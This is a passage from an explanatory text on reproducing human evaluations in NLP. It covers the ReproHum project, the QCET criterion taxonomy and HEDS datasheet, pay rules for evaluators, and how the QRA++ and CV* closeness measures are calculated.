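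The six experiments were not a random sample of human evaluations in NLP, because they came only from authors who had kept their files and were willing to share them. If the sample had been random, an exact 95% confidence interval for the share of evaluations with at least one flaw would run from 54% to 100%. Reiter argues that authors who share their files probably care more about their research than those who did not reply, so other experiments are unlikely to be better. This seems plausible, but nobody can check it without the missing files.

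A larger problem is that "at least one flaw" covers very different things. Publishing crowdworkers' IDs is an ethical failure, but it does not change any system's score. Another of the papers contained wrong figures that made systems look better or worse than they were. Thomson and colleagues do not say for each flaw whether correcting it would change the original conclusion. Their finding is therefore good evidence that careless work is common in human evaluation, but it does not show how many published results are wrong.

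Anonymity also makes the flaws harder to assess. When the team asked about naming the papers, three authors were happy to be cited, two were not, and one did not mind. The team named nobody, since naming some would have helped readers identify the rest. But Belz and Thomson list the six experiments in their overview of the 2023 shared task and describe problems with several of them.

One of those problems affected only the first 10 of 100 items. Three evaluators had each rated these items, and the original authors kept only the ratings of the person they considered most experienced. That is a poor way to combine ratings, and another lab cannot copy it without knowing what "experienced" meant.

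### A reproduction that needed the original authors

For one of the six experiments, the effect of a bug can be compared with the effect of using new evaluators. Jannis Vamvas and Rico Sennrich, then at the University of Zurich, had built a system that looks for omissions and additions in machine translations. To find omissions, it deletes a phrase from the source sentence and checks whether the translation becomes more probable. If it does, the translation probably omits that phrase. To find additions, the system swaps the roles of source and translation.

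Two evaluators with a background in linguistics checked the results for translations from English into German. Each evaluator looked at about 700 highlighted passages, decided whether each passage was badly translated, and chose a reason from a list. The main result was precision, the share of highlighted passages that contained an error.

Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023), in *With a Little Help from the Authors*, repeated this experiment at Charles University in Prague. The original paper was well documented and its code was public, but the team could not run the annotation interface. Vamvas and Sennrich had adapted the open-source tool Doccano, which had since changed. The old version did not work either, because some of the software it relied on was no longer available.

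With ReproHum's permission, the Prague team asked the original authors for help. The authors had kept a Docker image, which packaged the interface with all the software it needed, and it ran. Plátek and colleagues concluded that it is almost impossible to publish a fully reproducible paper without trying to reproduce it from start to finish.

They also found that the analysis script kept only the last annotation when a sentence had several, the same mistake as in the basketball example. Correcting it restored 54 annotations in the original data and 56 in their own, less than 4% of the total. To stay close to the published figures, they based their main comparison on the uncorrected script:

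| Precision | Original | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted additions that were true additions | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Highlighted additions with any translation error | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| Highlighted omissions that were true omissions | 36.3% | 14.2% |
| Highlighted omissions with any translation error | 39.4% | 22.1% |

The figures for additions are close, but those for omissions fall well outside the original's 95% confidence intervals. The bug accounts for little of this difference. Correcting the script on the original data changes the last figure in the table from 39.4% to 39.7%, while with new evaluators it was 22.1%.

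Most of that drop comes from a single answer option. The original evaluators said 107 times that a translation was bad because it left out something trivial or easy to infer, but the new evaluators said so only 7 times. Instead, the new evaluators more often chose an option that called the translation good despite a similar omission (103 times, compared with 25 for the original evaluators). Both pairs seem to have often noticed the same omissions but disagreed about whether a harmless one made the translation bad.

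The two raters in each study agreed reasonably well on whether a passage was badly translated. Cohen's kappa was 0.53 in the original study and 0.60 in the reproduction, which found far fewer errors.

The original conclusions broadly held. The system was still more precise for omissions than for additions, although the gap in true errors shrank from 34 percentage points to 12. Many highlighted passages still contained other translation errors, and grammatical differences between English and German still explained many of the false alarms about additions.

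Plátek and colleagues also report CV*, a percentage that is lower when scores are closer. The values they give for the two omission figures, 19.56 and 15.34, are the standard deviations. The formula for CV* gives about 87 and 56, so the printed values make the two studies look much closer than they were.

Klubička and Kelleher (2023), at a second lab, repeated the same experiment in *HumEval'23 Reproduction Report for Paper 0040*. They could not get Doccano, the original interface, to work, so they put the passages in a Google spreadsheet, which the original authors had said was acceptable. Their evaluators were two translation students. Klubička and Kelleher found no published explanation of how to calculate the precision scores, so they compared the raw counts of each kind of answer.

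Belz and Thomson later calculated from those counts that the precision for highlighted omissions with any translation error was 35.3%, much closer to the original 39.4% than the Prague team's 22.1% was. The comparison is inexact because the two labs corrected the faulty script differently, and their corrections give slightly different counts even for the original data. But those counts differ by only a few passages, too few to explain the gap between the labs.

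Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment without the authors' help, but they needed that help to make the setup identical. The identical setup did not bring the results closer. The evaluators' backgrounds may have mattered more, since one of the Prague team's two evaluators was a public health student, but two people per study are too few to separate the effects of training from those of personal habits.

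## What a quality criterion such as fluency refers to

The original evaluators and the Prague evaluators disagreed about what made a translation "bad". Researchers and evaluators can disagree at least as much about what a word like "fluent" means, so two labs can both report fluency scores after asking people quite different questions.

### One name, several meanings

Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, collected definitions from published studies, including these:

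| Name in the paper | Text that evaluators judged | Definition or question |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Questions | "judging the question fluency" |
| Fluency | Poems | "is the poem grammatical and syntactically well-formed?" |
| Fluency | Questions | "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic" |
| Fluency | Sentences | "the extent to which a sentence is in proper, grammatical English" |
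| Grammaticality | Questions | "adherence to rules of syntax", consistent verb tenses and so on |
| Coherence | Remarks about video games | "grammaticality and fluency" |
| Coherence | Questions in a series | "measures if a question is coherent with previous ones" |

"How many moons does Tuesday have?" is grammatical, so it would score well for fluency if evaluators considered only grammar, as they did for the poems, but badly if they also had to consider logic.

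Different names can also have the same meaning. The sentence study's "fluency" is almost the same as "grammaticality" in the row below it. Four other studies measured how useful a text was for completing a task, and called this dialogue efficiency, usefulness, task completion and productivity.

The confusion also affects research on automatic metrics. Researchers often say that BLEU, which scores a text by its overlap with human-written ones, does not correlate consistently with fluency. Belz and colleagues doubt that anyone knows this, because the fluency studies may not have measured the same thing.

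### How the reviewers counted meanings

For their review of 20 years of text generation papers, Howcroft and colleagues copied each criterion's name, definition and question where the paper gave them. They also paraphrased what each evaluation seemed to measure, then grouped similar evaluations and gave each group a standard name. This reduced the 204 names in the papers to 71 criteria.

Authors used "fluency" with 15 different meanings, "readability" with 10, "coherence" with 8 and "clarity" with 4. The published list for fluency includes one combination twice, so the correct number may be 14. About half of the meanings of "fluency" were mixtures, such as grammaticality plus readability. Across the whole review, 50 of the questions put to evaluators combined two or more criteria. If a text is grammatical but hard to read, evaluators have to decide for themselves how much each criterion counts.

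The exact numbers are uncertain because the reviewers' agreement on criteria was low. Working in pairs raised it only from 0.12 to 0.19. The reviewers revised their instructions again after that test but did not report agreement for the final version. Some of the 15 meanings may therefore come from reviewers who read similar definitions differently. But the quoted definitions clearly differ, so "fluency" almost certainly has several meanings.

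### Three distinctions

In 2020, Belz and colleagues proposed classifying each criterion in three ways.

One way to classify a quality criterion starts with whether it concerns correctness, goodness or a feature. Grammaticality concerns correctness, because a text with no grammatical errors can't be any more grammatical. Fluency concerns goodness, since a text with no awkward phrases might still flow better. A feature is a property that is desirable only in some settings. Being funny, for example, might improve a story but would be out of place in a nursing report.

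A criterion can also concern form, content or both. Grammaticality concerns form, because a nonsensical sentence can be grammatical. Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning of the original concerns content. Belz and colleagues give coherence as an example of both, since either bad wording or muddled ideas can make a text incoherent.

The remaining distinction is what evaluators compare the text with, if anything. They can judge how poetic a poem is from the text alone. To judge whether a question can be answered from a passage, they need the passage, which was the system's input. To judge factual accuracy, they need an outside source of knowledge.

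Three distinctions with three options each give 27 possible groups. "Fluency" in the poem study belongs with grammaticality in the group for correctness of form, judged alone. The study that asked about grammar and logic together used a criterion that falls into three groups. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for recording how a study was run, has a question for each distinction. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), which presents a benchmark for Quebec French, classes its criterion as form, judged alone, in its completed datasheet.

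The groups are too broad to identify a criterion by themselves. For example, grammaticality and spelling accuracy are in the same group. Belz and colleagues also grouped one paper's "faithfulness" with another's "content similarity" and concluded that they were not really distinct. But the definition of faithfulness excludes unsupported information, while the definition of content similarity covers only how much of the original content is kept. A text that kept all the original content and added an invented fact would fail on faithfulness but could do well on content similarity.

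### The standard set of 2025

Belz and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a standard vocabulary would help a great deal but seemed "unrealistic for now", because researchers were so used to making up their own criteria. In 2024, Belz, Mille and colleagues released an interactive browser for such a vocabulary, the Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy (QCET), and noted that criterion names and definitions still differed widely. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) describes how QCET was derived.

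The QCET taxonomy began with the 71 criteria from the earlier review. Its developers added others they could think of, keeping only those for which they found a published example, which brought the total to 92. They then examined 120 randomly chosen ACL papers from 2022 to 2024, which contained 455 uses of a criterion, and found 19 new criteria. These counts should add up to 111, which is the number in the extended version, *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (2025). The conference paper gives 114, with no explanation of the difference.

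Nearly all the new criteria came from automatic metrics, so the list probably already covered most of what researchers ask people to judge. However, the same team wrote the list and decided what counted as new.

QCET sorts criteria first by what the text is compared with, then by type (correctness, goodness or feature), then by form and content. It adds a fourth kind of comparison, with target outputs such as human-written reference texts. Each criterion has a code, and fluency is QOG-w-3 because it is the third criterion in the group covering quality of the output alone (QO), goodness (G) and the whole text (w). Each entry also includes a definition, a published example and sample questions for evaluators.

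Belz and colleagues identify a criterion by what counts as a better system in an evaluation. In one study, eight people used a dialogue system to reserve flights. In another, 200 people tried to complete tasks with two web search algorithms. Both studies measured how long people took, and a better system was one that let them finish sooner. Both therefore fall under the same QCET criterion, Task Completion Speed.

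### From "naturalness" to a specified criterion

The extended version works through a 2018 study by Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, in which people rated sentences that three systems had generated from data. The paper called one criterion "naturalness" but did not define it. Evaluators answered the question "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" on a six-point scale. The mapping goes as follows:

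1. The name and the question don't quite match, so the question takes priority, because it is what evaluators answered.
2. The question mentions only the utterance. The criterion therefore belongs with those judged alone, even though evaluators also saw the input data and another system's output.
3. The question does not ask about errors, and sounding more like a native speaker is always better. That makes it a goodness criterion.
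4. Either the wording or the content could give away a non-native speaker, so the criterion concerns the whole text.
5. Humanlikeness is in this group and would fit, but it has a narrower version, Native Speaker Likeness, which fits better.

QCET also has a criterion called Naturalness, which concerns whether something is natural to say in context. Belz and colleagues give the example of asking whether someone's bank account is overdrawn while giving them cooking instructions. A native speaker could easily have produced the question, but it is unnatural at that moment.

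If a second lab knew only that the original study had measured naturalness, it might show evaluators the whole conversation and ask whether each sentence fitted. The bank question would then score badly, although it would have scored well in the original study. If the lab knew that the criterion was Native Speaker Likeness, it could ask the right question, even in another language or with a different kind of scale.

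The lab could also decide how much else to change. Of the 18 properties in the 2020 classification, three describe the criterion, three the mode of evaluation and twelve the experimental design. Belz and colleagues use these properties to define three degrees of reproducibility. In the first, all 18 stay the same. In the second, the design may change, for example by using more evaluators. In the third, the mode may change too, so the lab could replace ratings with side-by-side comparisons. If the systems then ranked differently, the lab would know that it had at least set out to measure the same thing.

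A reproduction still needs the original materials after the criterion has been named. Seeing the input and a competing output may have influenced the 2018 ratings, so a close reproduction would have to show both to its evaluators. The mapping also cannot recover information that a paper left out. Belz and colleagues assigned "judging the question fluency" to Fluency, but admitted that they might have chosen differently if they had seen what evaluators were asked.

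### Would two people choose the same criterion?

Neither the conference paper nor the extended version reports a test in which people independently mapped the same studies to QCET. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used language models to map 7,418 differently worded criteria from recent papers. Two people then rated how well a sample of 155 mappings fitted, giving averages of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. These scores suggest that the mappings were acceptable, but they do not show that either person would have chosen the same criterion without seeing the model's answer.

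The models also received only the criteria's names, which Belz and colleagues had found to be a poor guide. A model given only "naturalness" would probably have wrongly chosen Naturalness for the 2018 study. On the first pass, at least 5,111 of the 7,418 names (69%) had no strong match in QCET. Some of these were probably extraction errors or very specific to one task, but many may contain too little information to be matched.

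The designers have classified some criteria in more than one way. In 2020 they classed one fluency study as concerning form alone, but QCET classes Fluency as a property of the whole text. The 2025 conference paper describes coherence as a property of the whole text, yet gives it a code that places it under content. Some of these differences are normal revisions, but other researchers will presumably find these cases difficult too.

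### New tasks and different purposes

A fixed vocabulary may not suit new kinds of system. Yang and colleagues had to add six criteria to QCET: engagingness, creativity, empathy, toxicity, bias, and whether a system refuses requests appropriately. Bias was left out deliberately, since Belz and colleagues had suggested a separate taxonomy for social, legal and ethical criteria, but the other five omissions are harder to explain that way.

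Belz and colleagues reply that QCET describes what researchers already measure, not what they should measure. Researchers can add criteria as needed, especially features, since almost any property of a text could be one. Yang and colleagues' six additions support this, because they all fitted under existing branches. But if every team adds its own criteria, the field could end up with hundreds of overlapping names again.

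Standard sets of criteria can also conflict. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) defines naturalness as how plausible it is that a human produced the response, which QCET would call Humanlikeness. A paper that claims to use the standard definition of naturalness would still have to specify which set the definition comes from.

A shared name could also hide differences in purpose. In 2020, Belz and colleagues treated the time translators save by editing a system's output as a measure of translation quality, comparable to asking users of a dialogue system whether they would use the system. But a translator might edit the output quickly and still dislike the translation system.

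They answer that the criterion is only one part of the description, and that researchers should record the task, users and method separately. Researchers should expect two evaluations to agree on which system is better only if the systems, task and data are the same. This approach works for the flight and search studies, which have different settings but clearly measure the same thing. It works less well for the translators, because it is disputable whether editing speed and willingness to use a system belong under the same criterion.

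### The same definition, understood differently

Evaluators at different labs may understand the same definition differently. QCET defines Fluency circularly: a better system produces more fluent outputs. Belz and colleagues did this deliberately, to avoid words such as "readable" that belong to other criteria. The accompanying note is more helpful, describing fluent text as flowing well and being easy to absorb, though not necessarily simple. The note on Readability adds that very short, repetitive sentences would score well for readability but not for fluency.

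The fluency scale in the imaginary study of systems A and B blurs this distinction because it runs from "barely readable" to "reads like the work of a good writer". Two evaluators could both follow the instructions and still score a plain, choppy summary differently, with one giving it a 4 for being easy to read and the other a 2 for being badly written.

More detailed wording can help, but it may also change the criterion. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), a study of language models as judges, gives five wordings of the grammaticality criterion. The shortest covers only whether the text is grammatical, while a longer one lists misspellings among the errors to consider. QCET treats spelling as a separate criterion, so an evaluator who followed the longer version would be judging two criteria.

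Some evidence suggests that evaluators do not always keep criteria apart. Belz and colleagues note that studies often find correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between seemingly very different criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning, even when researchers collect the ratings separately to prevent confusion. Evaluators may be giving a general impression each time, or better systems may be better at both. A lab could investigate by including some texts that are easy to read but get the meaning wrong, and others that are accurate but awkward. If evaluators gave both kinds similar scores on both criteria, a clearer written definition would not have solved the problem.

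## How ReproHum repeats an experiment

Even if a lab knows what "fluency" meant in the original study, it must still decide how many people to recruit, what to pay them and how to handle details that nobody recorded. ReproHum gave its partner labs common rules for these decisions and revised some of the rules during the project.

### The original design

Belz and colleagues designed ReproHum to separate the effects of factors that are mixed together in one-off reproductions. Suppose studies with many evaluators reproduce better than studies with few, but also tend to have easier tasks. Nobody could then tell whether the number of evaluators or the easier tasks explained the better reproducibility. A controlled design avoids this problem by giving both groups the same mix of tasks.

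The team chose three factors:

- **Number of evaluators:** 1 to 5, or more than 5.
- **Cognitive complexity:** low, medium or high, which the team judged from the task and the interface.
- **Training or expertise:** neither, one of them, or both.

These make 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, and the 20 fully described experiments did not cover them all. The team therefore settled for six experiments in which each combination of evaluator number and complexity occurred once, as did each combination of evaluator number and training or expertise. The table shows one arrangement that would meet these conditions, with the level of training or expertise in each cell.

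| | Low complexity | Medium complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 evaluators | Neither | One | Both |
| More than 5 evaluators | One | Both | Neither |

Both rows contain every level of complexity and every level of training or expertise, so neither factor alone could explain better reproduction in the bottom row. But with only three experiments in each row, one unusual experiment could determine which row appears to reproduce better. Six experiments also cover at most six of the nine combinations of complexity and training, so the design could not fully show how those two factors interact.

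Two labs would repeat each experiment, in up to three rounds:

| Round | What changes from the original |
|---|---|
| 1 | The people who evaluate |
| 2 | The people, and either their number or the complexity of the task |
| 3 | The people, their number and the complexity of the task |

An experiment would move to the next round if the results were close enough, although the published outline does not define "close enough". If they were not, the labs would repeat the round with more evaluators and a simpler task, and continue only if their two results were closer than before. Because the labs would change both at once, they could not tell which change had caused an improvement.

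### Standardise, then reproduce twice

The team abandoned this design in 2023, after finding that authors could not supply many details and that the files from the chosen experiments contained errors. Belz and colleagues considered several alternatives. Using a larger pool of papers would have required several times as much correspondence with authors. Going ahead with incomplete information would have left different gaps in each experiment. Correcting the errors would have changed each experiment differently, so the repeats would not strictly have been reproductions. New evaluations designed from scratch might not have resembled the studies that NLP researchers run.

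The new plan, "standardise-then-reproduce-twice", combined parts of these options. The team would choose a somewhat larger set of published studies and use fewer values for each factor. They would then standardise each study and correct its errors. Two labs would run each corrected study, and the team would compare the labs' results with each other instead of with the original results.

This plan suits experiments whose original run was faulty. If the original script showed evaluators the wrong system's texts, a careful repeat should give different scores, and it would be odd to count that difference against the experiment's reproducibility. However, the plan does not test the published result. In the imaginary fluency study, system A scored 4.0 and system B 3.5. If two new labs both gave A 3.4 and B 3.6, their perfect agreement would count as excellent reproducibility, even though both rated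 B higher.

### What the team did instead

The second batch of experiments followed the new plan only in part. In their overview of the 2023 shared task, Belz and Thomson said they would correct known problems before sharing the next experiments with labs, and would relax the demand for strict repetition "somewhat". But in 2024 they still described the repeats as strictly controlled to be comparable with both the original and each other. Where two labs had finished an experiment, Belz and Thomson compared each lab's results with the original and with the other lab's, and they included the original scores in the experiment's overall CV*. The 2025 overview by Belz and colleagues does the same. The 2024 and 2025 overviews refer readers to the 2023 paper for the design, but neither discusses this departure from it.

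ReproHum planned to repeat each experiment twice and compare the two new runs. The second batch had 21 experiments. By the 2025 overview, partner labs had completed both repeats for seven of them and one repeat for another eight, so the planned comparison is possible only for those seven.

Keeping the original in the comparison was arguably the better choice, since most readers want to know whether the published result holds. But a poor score may then reflect a mistake in the original, a difference in how the labs ran the experiment, or unstable judgments.

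The later rounds did not take place in the shared tasks either. The second batch used new experiments instead of repeating the first six under increasingly different conditions, so the results do not show whether an experiment that reproduced well would still do so with fewer evaluators or a harder task.

The balanced comparison is also missing. In 2024 and 2025 the organisers still said they aimed for equal numbers of experiments with each property, but the 2025 overview looks for tendencies among whichever experiments the labs had finished. Those experiments differ in several ways at once, which is the problem the controlled design was meant to solve.

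### Planning and approval

The partner labs agreed on a common approach so that their results would be comparable. A lab first plans a repeat that is as close to the original as possible and checks that it has all the materials. It then applies for ethics approval, which universities normally require for any experiment with people.

In *ReproHum #0927-3*, González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024) describe how they repeated an evaluation of DExperts at the University of Santiago de Compostela. DExperts is a method for steering language models away from toxic text. In the original study, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk compared 960 pairs of texts, with three people judging each pair. The workers could choose how many pairs to do.

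After the first batch, ReproHum decided that all labs should use the same crowdsourcing site, which made the new runs more like each other but less like the original. The Santiago team therefore had to use Prolific, although the original experiment had used Mechanical Turk. The team could not post the 960 comparisons on Prolific as a batch of separate tasks, so it grouped them into 30 questionnaires of 32 and recruited three people for each. The original workers had to be in the United States or Canada and have at least 1,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk, while the new ones needed more than 200 previous submissions on Prolific and could also be in the UK or Australia.

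### Calculating fair pay

If the original study paid its evaluators, the new lab works out an hourly wage. Let *m* be the minimum wage where the lab is or where its evaluators are, whichever is higher. The formula is then

pay = max(*m* × *w* / *m*₀, *m*, £12)

where *w* is the hourly wage in the original study and *m*₀ is the minimum wage at the time and place of that study. If there was no minimum wage, the ratio *w* / *m*₀ is 1. For crowdworkers, only the minimum wage in the lab's own country counts. The lab converts the £12 into its own currency and rounds the result up.

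The ratio gives evaluators in a repeat a similar incentive to those in the original experiment, unless the original pay was too low to be fair. Suppose the original lab paid £15 an hour when the minimum wage was £10. A new lab in a country with a minimum wage of €12 would pay one and a half times that, or €18. If the original lab had paid only £5, the ratio would give €6, so the new lab would pay the £12 floor (about €14) instead.

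The Santiago team calculated a pay rate of €13.76 an hour, which it converted to £11.78. This is slightly below the minimum, possibly because the team converted the currency twice at different rates. The team allowed four minutes per comparison, so the pay was £0.79 per comparison and £25.28 for a questionnaire of up to 128 minutes.

Most people finished much faster than the maximum time, which the team had entered on Prolific as the expected time. González-Corbelle and colleagues report that they overpaid heavily as a result. Anyone who finished in 64 minutes earned about £23.70 an hour. The lab paid 91 people about £2,300 in total, more than the $2,000 limit that ReproHum had used when it first chose papers. A short pilot would probably have given a better time estimate.

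### Contact, the run and the report

Labs send their questions to the ReproHum team, not the original authors. The authors have already sent everything they have, and the team did not want to take more of their time than necessary. The team made an exception and let the Prague lab ask the authors for an annotation interface.

Labs also must not discuss their repeats with each other, in case they influence each other's results. For example, a lab that knew another lab had found system A better might check its own data more suspiciously if system B came out ahead.

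Next, the lab describes its planned experiment on a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS). In the second batch, the ReproHum team had to approve the completed form before the lab could start. This check gives the team a chance to notice unintended differences from the original experiment before rating begins.

The lab then identifies which kinds of result the original paper reports:

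- **Type I:** single scores, such as one system's average rating.
- **Type II:** sets of scores, such as the averages for all the systems.
- **Type III:** labels that evaluators attach to pieces of text.
- **Type IV:** conclusions, such as "A is more fluent than B".

Each type of result needs its own measure of closeness. Settling the list early also helps ensure that two labs compare the same results. Belz and Thomson found that some labs in the first batch had chosen different results from the same experiment, so nobody could compare them.

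The lab now runs the experiment exactly as the form describes. In its report, it describes the original experiment, lists every difference in the repeat, presents the two sets of results side by side, and states which conclusions held. Readers need the list of differences to see what changed besides the scores.

### The datasheet

Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, present the current version of the form. It has five sections:

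| Section | An example of what it asks |
|---|---|
| Paper and resources | Where can others find the materials? |
| Systems | What task do the systems perform? |
| Outputs, evaluators and design | Did any of the researchers act as evaluators? |
| Quality criteria | What exact question do evaluators see? |
| Ethics | Which committee approved the study? |

Researchers fill in the section on quality criteria once for each criterion. The form has 41 questions about the experiment and 21 about each criterion, so a study of three criteria needs 104 answers. The previous version had 29 questions plus 17 for each criterion, according to *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022).

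Much of the increase comes from splitting broad questions. The old form had a single question about what kind of evaluators took part. The new one has separate questions about whether they were experts in the subject, whether they were paid, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any were researchers on the study. These could have helped with the papers whose "expert annotators" turned out to be graduate students or colleagues.

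Splitting the questions does not guarantee useful answers. Here is how the team behind the imaginary fluency study might answer some of them:

| Topic | Vague answer | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | "We recruited students." | "We emailed all 42 master's students in linguistics and took the first three who replied." |
| Training | "We briefed the evaluators." | "They read the linked guide and rated two practice summaries, which we did not score." |
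| Quality checks | "We used attention checks." | "One extra summary had its words in random order. We would have dropped all ratings from anyone who gave it more than 2." |
| Question | "They rated fluency." | "'How fluent is this summary?', from 1 (barely readable) to 5 (reads like the work of a good writer)." |
| Final scores | "We averaged the ratings." | "Each system's score is the mean of its 12 ratings. We dropped none." |

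A second lab could follow the answers in the right-hand column but would have to ask the authors or guess to use those on the left. The online version of HEDS 3.0 flags blank fields and invalid combinations of answers, but it would accept a vague sentence.

Belz, who helped to design the datasheet, raised this problem with colleagues in 2023. They wrote that authors may feel they have answered every question on it when their answers are so general that others could still misread them. They suggested asking a third party to fill it in, to see where that person got stuck. ReproHum's procedure is close to this, because the lab that repeats an experiment has to fill in a form about it.

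The form also has no separate questions about the order in which evaluators see the items or how many items each person judges, both among the details that ReproHum often struggled to obtain. A careful researcher could report them under another heading, but the form doesn't prompt anyone to do so.

The form also takes time to complete. People who used the first version told Shimorina and Belz that it was mostly straightforward but a considerable burden. Shimorina and Belz understood why researchers might not bother, since the form mainly benefits later studies rather than the paper they complete it for. They were preparing a shorter version that would halve the effort, but the main form has since grown longer. Belz and Thomson say that the work becomes much quicker with practice and that the online tool turns the answers into a finished appendix. They do not say how many hours the form takes,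 and bringing in a third party would add to the time.

### How exact a repeat should be

For the first batch, the team tried to match the original experiments in every detail. Belz and Thomson report that the labs still corrected bugs differently, used different interfaces, and sometimes revealed to evaluators that the study was a reproduction.

The number of evaluators varied most. In a test of synthetic speech, the original study had 34 evaluators and the two repeats had 157 and 37. In another experiment, four people originally judged continuations of stories that ended in an idiom, but one of the new labs used 35. That moved the experiment from the "1 to 5" group to the "more than 5" group, although the design depended on keeping those groups separate.

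The team could not match some details of the original experiments. In the speech experiment, the authors said they had presented the recordings in random order using Google Forms. By the time of the repeats, the service could not shuffle the questions while keeping each recording with its answer, so the team gave both labs one random order to use for every participant. Another experiment's attention checks had not been recorded, so the team devised new ones for both labs to use.

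The earlier workaround became the policy for the second batch. Belz and Thomson called the attempt to match everything "ultimately infeasible" and argued that an evaluation should be robust to minor differences. When a detail was unclear, the labs drafted a solution and the project team settled on a version for both labs.

The argument for repeating an experiment exactly is that any change could explain a different result. If a lab alters the order of the summaries and B now beats A, the new order might be responsible. In principle, if an exact repeat gives a different result, the only possible explanations are the new evaluators, chance or a fault in the original. In practice, nobody can show that a repeat was exact, and the original researchers can always point to a detail they didn't write down.

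The argument for tolerance is that papers state their conclusions without limiting them to the exact experimental setup. A paper that says system A writes more fluently than system B does not restrict that claim to summaries shown in a particular order. If a tolerant repeat fails to reproduce the result, either the original result was unreliable or it depended on an unreported detail. The failure does not show which, but in both cases the published conclusion is too strong.

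This reasoning holds only if the differences are minor. Replacing trained linguists with crowdworkers could change what evaluators notice, so a failure to reproduce the result after such a change would be weak evidence against the original claim. The move from Mechanical Turk to Prolific is harder to judge. González-Corbelle and colleagues list the different pool of evaluators among the likely reasons their results differed from the original.

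Having two labs use the same solution helps narrow down why a reproduction failed. If the labs' results agree with each other but not with the original, possible causes include the shared solution and an error or a lucky result in the original study. If the labs' results differ, the shared solution can't explain the difference by itself. The more likely causes are the evaluators, the way each lab ran the study, and chance. But a mistake in the shared solution would affect both labs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if each had worked out the missing details alone.

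## How closeness between an original and its repeat is measured

A lab that repeats an experiment has to compare its results with the original ones, and the two almost never match exactly. ReproHum's partner labs compare them using QRA++ (QRA stands for quantified reproducibility assessment), a set of measures derived from the metrological definitions of repeatability and reproducibility.

### Why a verdict is hard to compare

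Researchers have often described the outcome of a reproduction in their own words. In their 2021 review, Belz and colleagues list one team whose parser made 16.7% more errors than the original, and another whose results stayed 20 points too low despite advice from the original author. A third team matched 9 of 18 scores, but its parser did not finish for the rest. Nobody can rank these outcomes, and different people would count different numbers of successes among them.

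The strictest rule would accept a repeat only if its scores were identical to the original's. Belz points out that 14% of the 513 pairs of scores in the review were identical, and nearly all of those came from automatic metrics. The rule would also treat tiny and huge discrepancies as the same failure. A looser rule would ask whether the original conclusions still hold, but people disagree about that, as the four teams that reran the essay-scoring paper did. Belz accepts that such judgments are informative, but wants a number that is comparable across studies.

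*Quantified Reproducibility Assessment of NLP Results* (Belz, Popović and Mille, 2022) tested the first version of QRA, which dealt only with single scores, on 18 combinations of a system and an evaluation measure, with 116 scores in all. *QRA++* (Belz, 2025) extends QRA to cover all four types of result that ReproHum's labs identify before they repeat an evaluation.

| Type | Result | Measure for two experiments | Measure for three or more |
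|---|---|---|---|
| I | Single scores | CV* | CV* |
| II | Sets of scores | Pearson's *r*, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ | Average *r* and ρ over pairs of experiments; Kendall's *W* |
| III | Labels | Cohen's κ | Krippendorff's α |
| IV | Conclusions | *P* | *P* |

For Type II, Pearson's *r* is high when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie close to a straight line. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ depend only on the order of the systems, as does *W*, which is used for more than two experiments.

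Type III uses the statistics that normally measure agreement between evaluators, but treats all the labels from one experiment as the work of a single rater. It therefore needs the original experiment's labels for each item. The ReproNLP organisers often did not have them, and their 2024 and 2025 overviews report no Type III results.

*P* is the share of system pairs that come out in the same order in both experiments:

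*P* = pairs in the same order / all pairs

Three systems make three pairs, and six make 15. A tie matches only another tie. If there are more than two experiments, *P* is the average over every pair of experiments. For two experiments with no tied systems, τ equals 2*P* − 1, so *P* and τ contain the same information.

### Calculating CV*

CV* is a version of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Belz gives the formula as

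CV* = (1 + 1/4*n*) × *s*\* / |*m*|, with *s*\* = *s* / *c*₄(*n*)

and multiplies the result by 100 to make it a percentage. Its parts are:

- ***n*** is the number of scores, including the original, and ***m*** is their mean.
- ***s*** is the usual sample standard deviation, √(Σ(*v*ᵢ − *m*)² / (*n* − 1)), where the *v*ᵢ are the scores.
- ***c*₄(*n*)** corrects *s*, which on average is too low in small samples. It equals √(2/(*n* − 1)) × Γ(*n*/2) / Γ((*n* − 1)/2), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. That comes to 0.798 for two scores, 0.886 for three and 0.965 for eight. The correction assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.
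- **1 + 1/4*n*** is a further correction for small samples, this time to the ratio. It is 1.125 for two scores and 1.083 for three.
- **Dividing by |*m*|** removes the unit, so that a rating and a percentage can both produce a CV*.

Yao and colleagues had built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories, and five people rated how readable its output was from 1 to 5. The mean was 4.71. When a lab at the University of Twente repeated the experiment, it was 3.85. The calculation goes as follows:

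1. Subtract 1 from both scores, so that the scale starts at 0. This gives 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Their mean is 3.28.
3. The standard deviation *s* is 0.86 / √2 = 0.608.
4. Dividing by 0.798 gives *s*\* = 0.762.
5. CV* is 1.125 × 0.762 / 3.28 = 0.2614, or 26.14%.

Belz and colleagues published this value in their 2025 overview. With only two scores, the corrections nearly cancel the √2 in step 3, so CV* is always 0.997 times the gap between the scores divided by their mean. The two readability scores therefore differ by about 26% of their mean after the shift.

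Two scores give a poor estimate of spread. In 2022, Belz and colleagues applied the method to PASS, a system that generates Dutch football reports for the supporters of one team or the other. For its clarity ratings, *s*\* was 0.583, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.75 to 3.92. The lower limit is meaningless because a standard deviation can't be negative. Belz recommends at least three scores and regards a CV* from two mainly as a description of those two scores.

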